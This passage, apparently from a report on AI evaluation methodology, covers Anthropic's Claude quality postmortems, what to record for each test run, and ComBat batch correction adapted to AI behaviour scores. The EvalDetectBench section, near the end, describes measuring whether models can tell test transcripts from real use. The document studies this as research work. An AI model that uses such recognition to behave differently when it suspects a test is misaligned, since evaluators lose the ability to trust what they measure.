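Developers can have similar trouble with their own services. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude was producing broken code and contradictory answers, and some suspected Anthropic of limiting quality to save computing power. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied this and attributed the problems to three separate bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected some requests to Sonnet 4,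 misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models, and a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip) affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, the first bug began on August 5 and worsened from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even a serious fault is hard to see in an average when it affects so few requests. If each affected request had been 20 points less likely to succeed, the average success rate in that hour would have fallen by 3.2 points (0.16 × 20). Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores typically have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, a 3.2-point difference between two single runs is only about 1.5 standard errors.

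Claude runs on three types of chip, and the symptoms varied by hardware as well as by model, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* notes that internal checks missed the faults at first and that Anthropic identified them only after many user reports.

The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 followed a similar course. Users noticed forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits faster than expected, probably because the bug that discarded earlier reasoning also stopped the software from reusing saved work.

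| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the faults | Servers, request routing and compiler | Claude Code's default settings, handling of past reasoning and system prompt |
| Direct users of the API | Affected | Unaffected |
| What users noticed | Odd characters, broken code, contradictory answers | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, weaker code |
| Why the faults were hard to trace | Symptoms differed by model and hardware | Changes reached different users on different dates, and unrelated experiments hid one bug |

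Anthropic's tests in 2026 had shown that the lower reasoning effort made Claude slightly less capable, and the company accepted this in return for faster answers. But the reasoning bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. The new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing found no harm from it. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

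The dates in Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem help explain why tracing the faults took so long. The lower effort setting lasted from March 4 to April 7 and the reasoning bug from March 26 to April 10, so they overlapped for 12 days. Restoring the old effort setting on April 7 could not have fully fixed the problem for users also affected by the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

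Running the same tasks through the API and through Claude Code would have helped in 2026, because only the Claude Code scores should have fallen. This comparison would have helped much less in 2025, because the faults affected both.

Saved sessions also allowed an investigation that would have been impossible with only final scores. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match it closely.

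### What to record for each run

To explain a later shift in scores, an evaluator needs a record of the whole setup, made at the time of the test. The following list combines Verma's checklist with the causes of the score shifts described above.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, system prompt, reasoning setting |
| Prompt | The complete text as sent, including examples and separators |
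| Questions | Benchmark version and an identifier for each question |
| Answer generation | Temperature, other sampling settings, token cap, share of answers that hit the cap |
| Harness | Version, tools, limits on steps and time |
| Machines | Hardware type, guaranteed and maximum memory and processor time, number of infrastructure errors |
| Environment | Software versions, access to the internet and project history, results of the reference solutions |
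| Serving | Inference engine and its settings, or the API used, with date, time and failed requests |
| Scoring | Version of the extraction code or judge, and the grade for each question |
| Output | Every raw answer and the full transcript of each agent's actions |

Raw output is especially useful because evaluators can apply new scoring software to old answers. If the old answers get a different score, the software caused the difference. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown whether an update requires new runs, only regrading, or neither. When the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again because the tasks or their environment changed. When the second changes, they can regrade saved results, and when the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

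If an evaluator installs a new harness and raises the memory limit in the same week, they can't tell how much each change shifted the scores, even with a complete record of both. Where possible, evaluators should change one part at a time and run the same model before and after each change.

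## How ComBat estimates and removes batch effects

Biologists developed ComBat for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Laboratories usually process these samples in small batches. *Adjusting batch effects in microarray expression data using Empirical Bayes methods* (Johnson, Li and Rabinovic, 2007) reports that earlier corrections were often complicated and needed more than 25 samples per batch, but most microarray studies had far fewer.

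When a batch has only six samples, correcting it by subtracting its average for each gene can add as much error as it removes, because that average depends heavily on which tissues happened to be in the batch. ComBat steadies the estimate for each gene by using the typical shift across all the thousands of genes measured in the batch. This helps because whatever disturbs one gene's readings usually disturbs many others.

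Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, compared six correction programs and found that ComBat beat the other five on most measures. In brain imaging, according to Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Image harmonization*, a batch can be a scanner or a hospital, and the features are measurements such as the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) in different regions.

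### The model

ComBat describes each reading with one equation:

yᵢⱼᵥ = αᵥ + xᵢⱼβᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥεᵢⱼᵥ

The index i stands for the batch, j for the sample or person within it, and v for the feature.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| yᵢⱼᵥ | The reading | Thickness of one region in one person |
| αᵥ | The feature's baseline | The region's average thickness |
| xᵢⱼ | Covariates, known characteristics that affect the reading | Age and sex |
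| βᵥ | The effect of the covariates | Thinning per year of age |
| γᵢᵥ | The batch's shift | How far the scanner reads too high or too low |
| δᵢᵥ | The batch's effect on spread | 1 for normal scatter, 2 for double |
| εᵢⱼᵥ | Remaining variation, with mean 0 and variance σᵥ² | Differences between people of the same age and sex, plus random error |

The shift γ corresponds to the setup effect in the earlier equation for an AI score. The factor δ allows for a setup that also enlarges or shrinks the differences between samples.

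### From raw readings to corrected ones

ComBat begins with an ordinary regression for each feature, using the covariates and a marker for each batch. The batch shifts must average zero across all samples, so α describes the pooled data. ComBat then standardizes every reading:

z = (y − α̂ − xβ̂)/σ̂

Hats mark estimates, and σ̂ is the standard deviation that remains after accounting for covariates and batch shifts. The formula does not subtract γ, so z still contains the batch effect. Genes differ greatly in average activity and variability, and without standardizing, these differences would distort comparisons of batch effects between genes.

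Suppose the expected thickness of a region is 2.40 mm at age 70, and σ̂ is 0.10 mm. A 70-year-old whose scan shows 2.61 mm has a z of (2.61 − 2.40)/0.10, or 2.1.

ComBat next calculates the mean and variance of z for each feature in each batch. If the scanner's mean for this region is 1.2 and its variance is 4, the scanner seems to read 1.2 standard deviations too high and to double the normal scatter.

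The next step, shrinkage, pulls each feature's estimated shift toward the batch's average across features:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄)/(nτ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of samples in the batch, γ̂ is the feature's own estimated shift, and γ̄ is the average of these estimates over all features in the batch. τ² is the variance of the estimates across features, and δ² is the variance of this feature's z values within the batch. The result is a weighted average of γ̂ and γ̄ in which γ̂ has weight nτ²/(nτ² + δ²).

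Let γ̂ be 1.2, γ̄ 0.2, τ² 1 and δ² 4. For a batch of 6 people,

γ* = (6 × 1 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.2)/(6 × 1 + 4) = 8/10 = 0.8

For a batch of 36 people,

γ* = (36 × 1 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.2)/(36 × 1 + 4) = 44/40 = 1.1

The small batch's estimate moves much further because it is less reliable. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 6 readings has a standard error of 0.82, compared with 0.33 for 36 readings. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data itself, and ComBat does so using the other features in the same batch.

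ComBat probably shrinks the estimates for small batches too little, because it calculates τ² from the estimated shifts, which vary partly by chance. In the batch of 6, chance would contribute about 4/6, or 0.67, of the total variance of 1 if errors in different features are independent. Setting τ² to the remaining 0.33 would lower the weight on the feature's own estimate from 0.6 to about 0.33, and γ* from 0.8 to about 0.53.

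ComBat also shrinks the variances:

δ²* = (θ + ½Σ(z − γ*)²)/(n/2 + λ − 1)

ComBat chooses the variance prior's parameters, λ and θ, to match the mean and variance of the batch's variances across features. The shrinkage formulas for the batch's mean and variance effects each need the other's result, so ComBat alternates between them until the values settle. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, found that the prior keeps a disproportionate influence on the variance estimate as batches grow. A poor prior can distort that estimate even with more than about 100 people.

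Finally, ComBat removes the shift, rescales the spread and restores the baseline and covariate effects:

y* = (σ̂/δ*)(z − γ*) + α̂ + xβ̂

With the large batch's shift of 1.1 and a δ* of 2, the 70-year-old's corrected thickness is (0.10/2)(2.1 − 1.1) + 2.40, or 2.45 mm. The original measurement was half of the scanner's standard deviation above its average for that age, and the corrected one is half a normal standard deviation above the expected 2.40 mm. The data still include the expected thinning with age because ComBat adds it back.

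### Assumptions

The correction is only as good as the model behind it.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The analyst knows each sample's batch, and the batch effect is constant within it | Gradual drift or an unrecorded change stays in the data |
| The batch shifts and rescales a feature in the same way for every sample | Effects on only some samples remain |
| Covariates have the same straight-line effect in every batch | ComBat mistakes different slopes, or curves, for batch effects |
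| Batches do not differ in important ways that the covariates leave out | ComBat removes real differences |
| Samples are independent | Repeated measurements of one person distort the estimates |
| Errors are roughly normal | Counts and proportions need a transformation or another version of the method |
| Within a batch, shifts follow a normal distribution across features, and variances an inverse gamma distribution | Shrinkage pulls unusual features toward the wrong value |
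| The batch does not alter correlations between features | These differences survive the correction |

Johnson and colleagues also offered a nonparametric version that does not assume normal and inverse gamma distributions but still pools information across features. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, addressed the last assumption with CovBat, an extension that also makes the correlations between features more similar across scanners. This matters for machine learning because a model that combines many features can use scanner differences that don't appear in any single feature.

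The assumption of equal slopes is easy to violate. Suppose a scanner multiplies every true value by S and then adds A. Its readings are

S(α + xβ + ε) + A = (Sα + A) + x(Sβ) + Sε

ComBat can absorb the changed baseline into γ and the changed scatter into δ, but it has no term for the changed slope Sβ. A scanner that reads everything 20% high also exaggerates the effect of age by 20%, and ComBat does not correct this.

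Jodoin and colleagues tested the problem by altering brain measurements from 441 healthy adults, so they knew what the corrected values should be. ComBat aligned the groups when the age slope was multiplied by 0.8, but not when it was multiplied by 0 or 1.8. At 1.8, ComBat also estimated the spread incorrectly.

Unequal slopes may also explain a failure of ComBat reported in *iComBat* (Tomo and Nakaki, 2025). The simulations had 500 features, of which 50 truly differed between treated and untreated samples. In the basic scenario, tests found 20.5% of the real differences before correction and 82.7% after ComBat, with no increase in false positives. When the effect of age was 100 times as strong, tests on the corrected data found only 17.6%. Tomo and Nakaki suggest that very strong covariate effects may limit the method. But their simulation multiplied each whole reading by a factor that depended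 on its batch, so the age slope was 1.8 times as steep in one batch as in another. The resulting error would have grown with the age effect.

ComBat can work with smaller batches than its predecessors could, but a handful of samples is still too few. Jodoin and colleagues estimated the correction from groups of different sizes and tested it on people they had held out. When they estimated it from fewer than 8 people, it fitted those people much better than it fitted the held-out group. It worked reasonably well with 16 to 32 people and approached its best accuracy at 64. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (2025) did not use ComBat, partly because one of its three scanner groups had only 11 scans.

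### Repeated measurements and nonlinear change

Ordinary ComBat treats two scans of one person as if they came from two different people. Longitudinal ComBat, which Beer and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds an intercept for each person:

yᵢⱼᵥ(t) = αᵥ + xᵢⱼ(t)βᵥ + ηⱼᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥεᵢⱼᵥ(t)

Here t is the time of the visit, and the intercept ηⱼᵥ is a stable difference between a person's measurements and what the covariates predict. If someone's cortex is always 0.15 mm thicker than expected for their age, the intercept accounts for it. The method subtracts this difference before estimating the scanner effects and restores it at the end. Taking stable differences out of the error term makes changes within a person easier to detect.

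The model assumes that people's intercepts come from a single normal distribution with a mean of zero. It can be fitted even if nobody is scanned on more than one scanner, but then only this assumption distinguishes a scanner that reads high from a group of people with thicker cortex.

Beer and colleagues applied the method to cortical thickness in 663 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Scanners affected both the average and the spread of the thickness measurements in various brain regions. According to *Site effects how-to and when* (Bayer and colleagues, 2022), the correction worked well enough that the final models of brain change did not need a term for the scanner.

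In simulations, longitudinal ComBat had more power to detect change over time than ordinary ComBat and produced slightly fewer false positives. It also controlled false positives better than the common approach of leaving the data uncorrected and adding the scanner to the final regression.

Longitudinal ComBat still assumes that change over time follows a straight line, but many brain regions shrink faster in old age. If one scanner mostly examined older people, a linear method could wrongly attribute that faster shrinkage to the scanner. *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations* (Desai, Shou and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the straight-line term xβ with smooth curves. The data determine the shape of each curve, and a penalty limits unnecessary bends.

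Desai and colleagues compared their version with longitudinal ComBat and with ComBat-GAM, which can fit curved trends but doesn't account for repeated measurements of the same person. Each simulated dataset had 200 people, five visits per person, 20 features and two scanners. The table shows how often statistical tests still detected a scanner effect after correction, in a scenario where decline accelerates with age.

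| Method | Allows curves | Has an intercept for each person | Shifts remaining | Differences in spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal ComBat | No | Yes | 89% | 7% |
| ComBat-GAM | Yes | No | 0% | 90% |
| Nonlinear longitudinal ComBat | Yes | Yes | 0% | 12% |

In a separate simulation with no scanner effects, longitudinal ComBat created shifts when the true change was nonlinear. The nonlinear version avoided this and did about as well as longitudinal ComBat when the true change was linear.

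Desai and colleagues also combined brain volumes from 250 people in ADNI and 254 in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging. They chose 20 regions that seemed to change nonlinearly with age. Before correction, average volume differed significantly between the two studies in 13 regions, and the spread of volumes differed significantly in 13. After correction, average volume did not differ significantly in any region, and the spread differed significantly in one.

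This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true volumes. ADNI selected people for cognitive impairment, while the Baltimore study selected healthy volunteers. The model included diagnosis as a covariate, but some of the difference it removed could still have been real.

### Correcting toward a reference batch

Standard ComBat moves every batch toward the average of the pooled data. Adding a new batch changes that average, which changes the corrected values of old samples. Tomo and Nakaki showed this with an epigenetic clock, which estimates a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. They added three groups of samples to an existing group, one at a time, and reran ComBat after each addition. The average change in earlier estimates was at most 0.39 years, but one person's estimated age changed by 2.2 years.

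*Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of ComBat that avoids this by letting the analyst choose one batch as a fixed reference. Here α is the reference batch's average, and γ and δ describe how the other batches differ from it. ComBat leaves the reference data unchanged and adjusts every other batch to match the reference's mean and variance. The paper also includes a version that corrects only the mean, for batches whose variance differs for real reasons. For example, cells grown under controlled conditions vary less than samples from patients.

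Jodoin and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hospitals, where new scanners keep arriving. They correct each scanner separately toward a large reference group that covers a wide range of ages:

y* = σ̂((δ*ᵣ/δ*ₘ)(z − γ*ₘ) + γ*ᵣ) + α̂ + xβ̂

The subscript m marks the new scanner and r the reference scanner. The formula removes the new scanner's shift and spread, as before, then applies the reference scanner's. Jodoin and colleagues estimate the correction from healthy people only and apply it to patients. When they included patients in the estimate, ComBat treated part of the disease effect as a scanner effect and made the patients' measurements look more normal.

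The iComBat method keeps old results fixed without choosing a single reference batch. It retains α, β and σ from the first analysis and estimates only the shift and spread of each new batch. In the epigenetic clock data, earlier age estimates did not change, and the results correlated at 0.997 with those from correcting all groups together. In the basic simulation, however, its false-positive rate was 6.7%, compared with 4.0% for ordinary ComBat.

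A fixed reference suits long-term monitoring because old and new results stay comparable. However, any error in the reference affects every later correction, so a small or unusual first batch is a poor choice of reference.

### Testing ComBat on people scanned on several machines

A correction can make scanners agree by removing real differences along with false ones. To check for this, researchers need to know what the corrected data should look like. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* (Richter, Winzeck and colleagues, 2022) used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers, taken on four machines in Cambridge, England, and Turku, Finland. The study treated each combination of site, machine and settings as a separate scanner.

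Some volunteers had two scans within 180 days, either on the same scanner or on different ones. The scanner effect was the extra variation between scans on different scanners, compared with scans on the same one. Another group returned more than a year after their first scan for follow-up scans on both the original scanner and a different one. Richter and colleagues treated the yearly change on the original scanner as the true change and compared the change measured across scanners with it.

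The study covered structural images, which show the size and thickness of brain regions, and diffusion images, which track the movement of water through tissue. It tested ordinary ComBat, longitudinal ComBat and ComBat-GAM.

| | Diffusion images | Structural images |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner effect before correction | Significant in most regions | None detected |
| Agreement with the true yearly change before correction | Poor in most regions | Good in most regions |
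| Agreement after correction | Much better | Slightly worse |

For the diffusion images, all three methods removed the significant scanner effects in the short-term scans, except in the white matter of the upper brain, where they only reduced the effect. Longitudinal ComBat left the largest effect there, at 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for ordinary ComBat. However, *Harmonization of diffusion MRI on healthy subjects using NeuroCombat and LongCombat* (2025) found that longitudinal ComBat removed scanner effects most consistently in smaller white matter regions. The best version of ComBat may therefore depend on the measurement and on how finely researchers divide the brain.

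Richter and colleagues also randomly assigned the volunteers to two meaningless groups 1,000 times and counted how often a test found a difference between them. No method had a false-positive rate significantly above the expected 5%, although longitudinal ComBat tended to have the lowest.

Correcting the structural images made several measurements worse. In the long-term scans, ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM increased the variation between scanners by 3 percentage points for the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Longitudinal ComBat avoided this but added 1 point for hippocampal thickness, possibly by chance. All the methods obscured part of the true change in whole-cortex thickness.

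Sampling error is one likely reason. Even if a scanner has no effect, the average of 16 people's standardized readings will typically differ from zero by about 1/√16, or 0.25 standard deviations. Subtracting that average shifts everyone on the scanner by the same amount, so anyone later scanned on another machine appears to have changed. Shrinkage reduces this error. Consistent with this, a version of ComBat without shrinkage obscured the true structural change in most regions.

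Shrinkage may itself have made ComBat's correction less accurate for the ventricles. Richter and colleagues suggest that scanners may affect fluid differently from tissue. If so, ComBat would have pulled the ventricles' estimated shift toward an average that came mostly from tissue. Correcting the ventricles separately was not possible because ComBat needs several features and the study had only one measurement of fluid volume.

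Structural images may still need correction, because the study could have missed a small scanner effect. All the machines came from one manufacturer and used the same structural settings, and only 23 people had short-term structural scans on two different scanners. In earlier studies with more people and more varied equipment, correction improved structural results. Richter and colleagues recommend correcting diffusion images but consider correction optional, and sometimes harmful, for structural images taken with matching settings on one manufacturer's machines. In most imaging studies, no one is scanned on more than one machine, so researchers cannot check directly for a scanner effect.

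## Applying batch correction to AI scores, and when it misleads

An evaluator can apply ComBat to AI scores by treating each model as a person, each measure of behavior as a brain region, and each setup as a scanner. The system under test is then the model alone, and the harness is part of the setup.

| ComBat term | Brain imaging | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A person | A model, or one version of it |
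| Feature | Thickness of one region | Rate of one behavior, such as cheating in one scenario |
| Batch | A scanner | A setup |
| Covariates | Age and sex | Developer, size, release date |
| Shift (γ) | The scanner reads too high | A stricter judge raises every model's cheating rate |
| Spread (δ) | The scanner exaggerates differences between people | A longer time limit widens the gaps between models |

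AI scores fit ComBat's assumptions less well than brain scans do, and the worst mismatch comes from the way evaluators usually introduce new tests.

### How well AI scores fit the assumptions

Brain studies often include hundreds of people, but an evaluator may have run only four or five models under a given setup. Suppose the scores of comparable models have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of four models then has a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points, which is about as large as the biggest average harness effect that Gringras found. Running each model a thousand times would not reduce this error, because it comes from which models happened to be in the batch.

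ComBat makes such estimates more stable by pooling many features, but this works only if the errors differ from feature to feature. A strong model tends to do well on most ability tests. If one setup happens to have the stronger models, nearly all of its scores will be high, and pooling will make the false shift look more certain.

Kim, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, tested when ComBat becomes unreliable. They drew smaller groups from a matched set of brain scans from two sites and compared the results with those from the full set. The estimated effect of age stayed stable when the groups had more than 162 people in total and the sites' average ages differed by less than four years. Those thresholds are specific to this kind of scan. More generally, the usual check, whether the leftover errors look normally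 distributed, can miss unstable estimates, as it did in this study. Repeating the correction on random subsets of the data was more informative.

Behavior measures also vary more in kind than genes do. A new judge may change measured cheating rates but not coding scores, if ordinary software grades the coding tasks. Shrinkage would then pull the estimated shift for coding toward the judge's effect on cheating. *Site effects how-to and when* gives a similar warning about combining brain measurements with different units and ranges. An evaluator could reduce the problem by correcting measures together only when they share a grader and a harness.

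Rates are also hard to correct because they cannot go below 0 or above 100%. *ComBat-met* (Wang, 2025) studied DNA methylation, the share of DNA copies that carry a chemical mark at a given site. In a simulated example, ordinary ComBat pushed some of these shares above 100%. The normal distribution approximated shares near 50% reasonably well but shares near 0 or 100% poorly, and misbehavior rates are often close to 0.

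The usual remedy is to convert each rate p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), make the correction, and convert back. Suppose a new judge raises one model's cheating rate from 50% to 60%, a rise of 0.41 on the logit scale. If the new judge gives another model a rate of 4%, subtracting ten points would correct it to −6%, while subtracting 0.41 from the logit gives 2.7%.

A rate of 0 has no logit, so analysts often add a small constant, such as 0.5, to the counts of bad and good runs. A model that never misbehaves then scores log(0.5/100.5), or −5.3, over 100 runs but −3.0 over 10 runs, so it will seem to have got worse if the new setup uses fewer runs. Analysts can avoid this by modeling the counts directly and accounting for the number of runs.

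The logit scale does not suit every setup effect either. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of innocent runs, a model with a true rate of 1% is measured at 4.0%, and a model with a true rate of 50% is measured at 51.5%. On the logit scale those shifts are 1.41 and 0.06, so no single logit shift corrects both models.

ComBat also assumes that a setup shifts every model's score by the same amount, but one of Gringras's harnesses moved two models' safety scores in opposite directions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters using 29,923 agent runs across nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

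Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, estimates how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks ("scaffold" is another word for harness). A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Reliability was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

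More tasks cannot make up for too few harnesses. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models could not exceed

V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × harness)/h)

Here V(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, V(model × harness) is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. ComBat has no term for how well a particular model suits a particular harness, so these effects stay in the corrected scores and look like real differences between models.

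### A light correction for evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) adapted ComBat's idea to tests of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The model reads transcripts of conversations with AI systems and answers up to five binary questions per transcript about whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

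The main result is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The real conversations involve many AI models, whose writing styles could affect the scores. To measure this, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions from six models and had six models score all of them, with about 50 transcripts for each of the 36 combinations of writer and scorer. A perfect scorer would have given every transcript a 0. On average, transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53 and those by Gemini models 0.60.

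| Source of variation in the scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the transcript | 11.25% |
| Which model read it | 27.08% |
| Particular combinations of writer and reader | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

Because every reader saw every writer's transcripts, the design separates reader effects from writer effects. The particular pairing of reader and writer mattered little, so a writer's style shifted most readers' scores in much the same way, which is the kind of shift ComBat is suited to correcting.

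People might also bring different tasks to different models. To check, Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message and had each reader write its own reply. The writer label then explained 1.0% of the variance, down from 2.8% when the original first reply was kept. Style therefore seems to matter more than the choice of tasks. Even after the reader had rewritten the last nine messages of a full transcript, the original writer still accounted for 9.9% of the variance.

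The correction applies only to the real transcripts and has four steps:

1. Group the transcripts by the writer's model family and by type (chat or agent work).
2. Within each group, subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Multiply by the standard deviation of the scores that the reader gives to its own family's transcripts, and add their mean.
4. Add 10% of the result to 90% of the original score.

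Suppose a transcript scores 0.80 in a group with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the reader's own family has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Steps 2 and 3 give 0.40 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60)/0.20, or 0.70. The final score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.79. The group's mean falls from 0.60 to 0.58, which leaves 90% of its distance from the family's mean and 81% (0.9²) of the variance between group means. Li and colleagues chose a low correction percentage because some groups are small and their means unreliable.

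| | Full ComBat | EvalDetectBench |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Laboratory, scanner or processing date | Writer's model family and type of conversation |
| Measures corrected together | Many, with shrinkage across them | One |
| Covariates | Keeps their effects in the data | None |
| Target | Pooled average or a reference batch | Reader's scores for its own family |
| Share of the estimated shift removed | All | 10% |

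To validate the correction, Li and colleagues compared the corrected AUROC with one based only on transcripts from the reader's own family. The correction raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to this reference for all six readers. The rank correlation between the two sets of results also rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but with six models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking can produce a gain of that size.

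A change as small as 10% should not have much effect on the AUROC, and ties may explain why it did. Each reader answered four or five questions, so any two of its original scores that differed were at least 0.2 apart. The correction usually moves a score by much less than that, so it rarely pushes a real transcript past a test transcript with a different score, but it can separate two with the same score. Each tie it breaks in the right direction adds half a point to the count of correctly ranked pairs used to calculate the AUROC.

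This would also explain why the ranking improved with a blend of only 5% and then barely changed as the blend rose to 45%. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with writing style. Comparing the results with those from breaking ties at random would help show how much. Li and colleagues call the method a "pragmatic correction" and do not claim to know how large its error could be.

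### When every new model gets a new setup

EvalDetectBench could measure the writer's effect because its design crossed writers with readers. Monitoring over time often lacks a crossed design, since evaluators tend to upgrade their tests just as new models arrive. If they test the old version of a model only under the old setup and the new version only under the new one, the difference in scores is, apart from random error, the sum of the real change and the change in the setup effect, and the scores alone can't separate the two. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016) describes the equivalent design in genomics, with one treatment per batch, as extreme but not uncommon.

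In the earlier example, misbehavior rose from 6% to 10% after both the agent and the setup had changed. The result of a correction depends on the method.

| Method | Change credited to the agent |
|---|---|
| No correction | The full 4 points |
| Centering each setup on its own average | None |
| ComBat with the agent's version as a covariate | No unique answer |

Centering fails because the average under the new setup includes the real change. ComBat cannot do better, because grouping the data by version gives the same groups as grouping it by setup. Its regression can therefore shift any amount between the version effect and the setup effect without changing the fit.

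Replacing the version label with a release date lets ComBat estimate the effect of the setup, but the estimate depends on an assumption about the trend. Suppose three successive models misbehave in 20%, 18% and 16% of runs under the old setup, and the next three in 10%, 8% and 6% under the new one. Within each setup, the rate falls by 2 points per release. A straight line would put the fourth model at 14%, so ComBat would attribute the other 4 points of the drop to the setup. But the developer may have made a real breakthrough between the third and fourth models, in which case ComBat would remove most of the largest improvement in the series.

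In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation in simulations. When the true trend was a straight line, ordinary ComBat worked even if the two batches covered different age ranges. When the trend was curved, ComBat misjudged the batch effect unless the ranges overlapped almost completely. They propose comparing only similar people from each batch and giving no answer when too few remain. Among 27 sets of brain scans, 242 of the 351 possible pairs were too different to compare, and adding more people of the same kinds would not have made them comparable.

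An AI evaluator could apply the same rule by estimating a setup effect only from models of similar age, size and type. In the example with six releases, there would be no such models to compare.

When no model or harness links two parts of the data, Bayesian methods can still produce an estimate, but it comes from the prior, and Hardy and colleagues note that priors "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components". Checking whether the corrected batches look alike can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that when batches contain different kinds of people, a perfect correction can fail this check and a poor one can pass. Centering would pass easily here because it makes the two versions' averages identical.

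### Partly unbalanced tests

If each setup tests some models from both groups, the data can separate the effect of the setup from the difference between the groups, but less precisely than the number of models suggests. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) calculated this loss of precision in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. Suppose an evaluator compares six models trained with a new safety method and six trained without it. The old setup tested one model with the method and five without, and the new setup tested five with it and one without.

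Only comparisons within a setup are free of the setup effect. For a setup with a models of one kind and b of the other, the effective sample size is

ν = 1/(1/a + 1/b)

Each setup contributes 1/(1/1 + 1/5), or 0.83, for a total of 1.67. An analyst who ignores the setups and compares six models with six would get 1/(1/6 + 1/6), or 3.

The variance of the estimated difference is σ²/ν, where σ² is the variance between models of the same kind. Here ν is 1.67, so the true standard error is σ/√1.67, or 0.77σ, but the analyst reports σ/√3, or 0.58σ. A difference that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually 1.46 standard errors from zero. In large samples, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 14%. Making every group a hundred times larger would not help, because the ratio of 1.67 to 3 would stay the same.

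This happens when the analyst corrects the scores first and then treats them as free of error, even if the correction accounted for the training method. Any error in the estimated setup effect shifts all the scores from that setup together. Five of the six models with the new training method share one setup, so the error looks like an effect of the method.

Nygaard and colleagues analyzed data from a study of the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone and a generic version. The study had 34 samples treated with Copaxone, 11 with the generic and 60 with other treatments, spread over 17 batches. Several batches contained only one of the two main drugs. When the researchers applied ComBat with treatment as a covariate and then tested for differences, they found 2,011 genes that seemed to respond differently to the two drugs. When they left the data uncorrected and included batch in the final analysis,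 they found 11 such genes. Both analyses aimed to keep false discoveries to 5% of the findings.

Some of the other 2,000 may be real differences that the second analysis missed. The comparison also does not exactly reproduce the published study, whose researchers prepared the data differently and counted two readings of each sample separately. However, ComBat still produced too many small p-values when Nygaard and colleagues replaced the measurements with random numbers.

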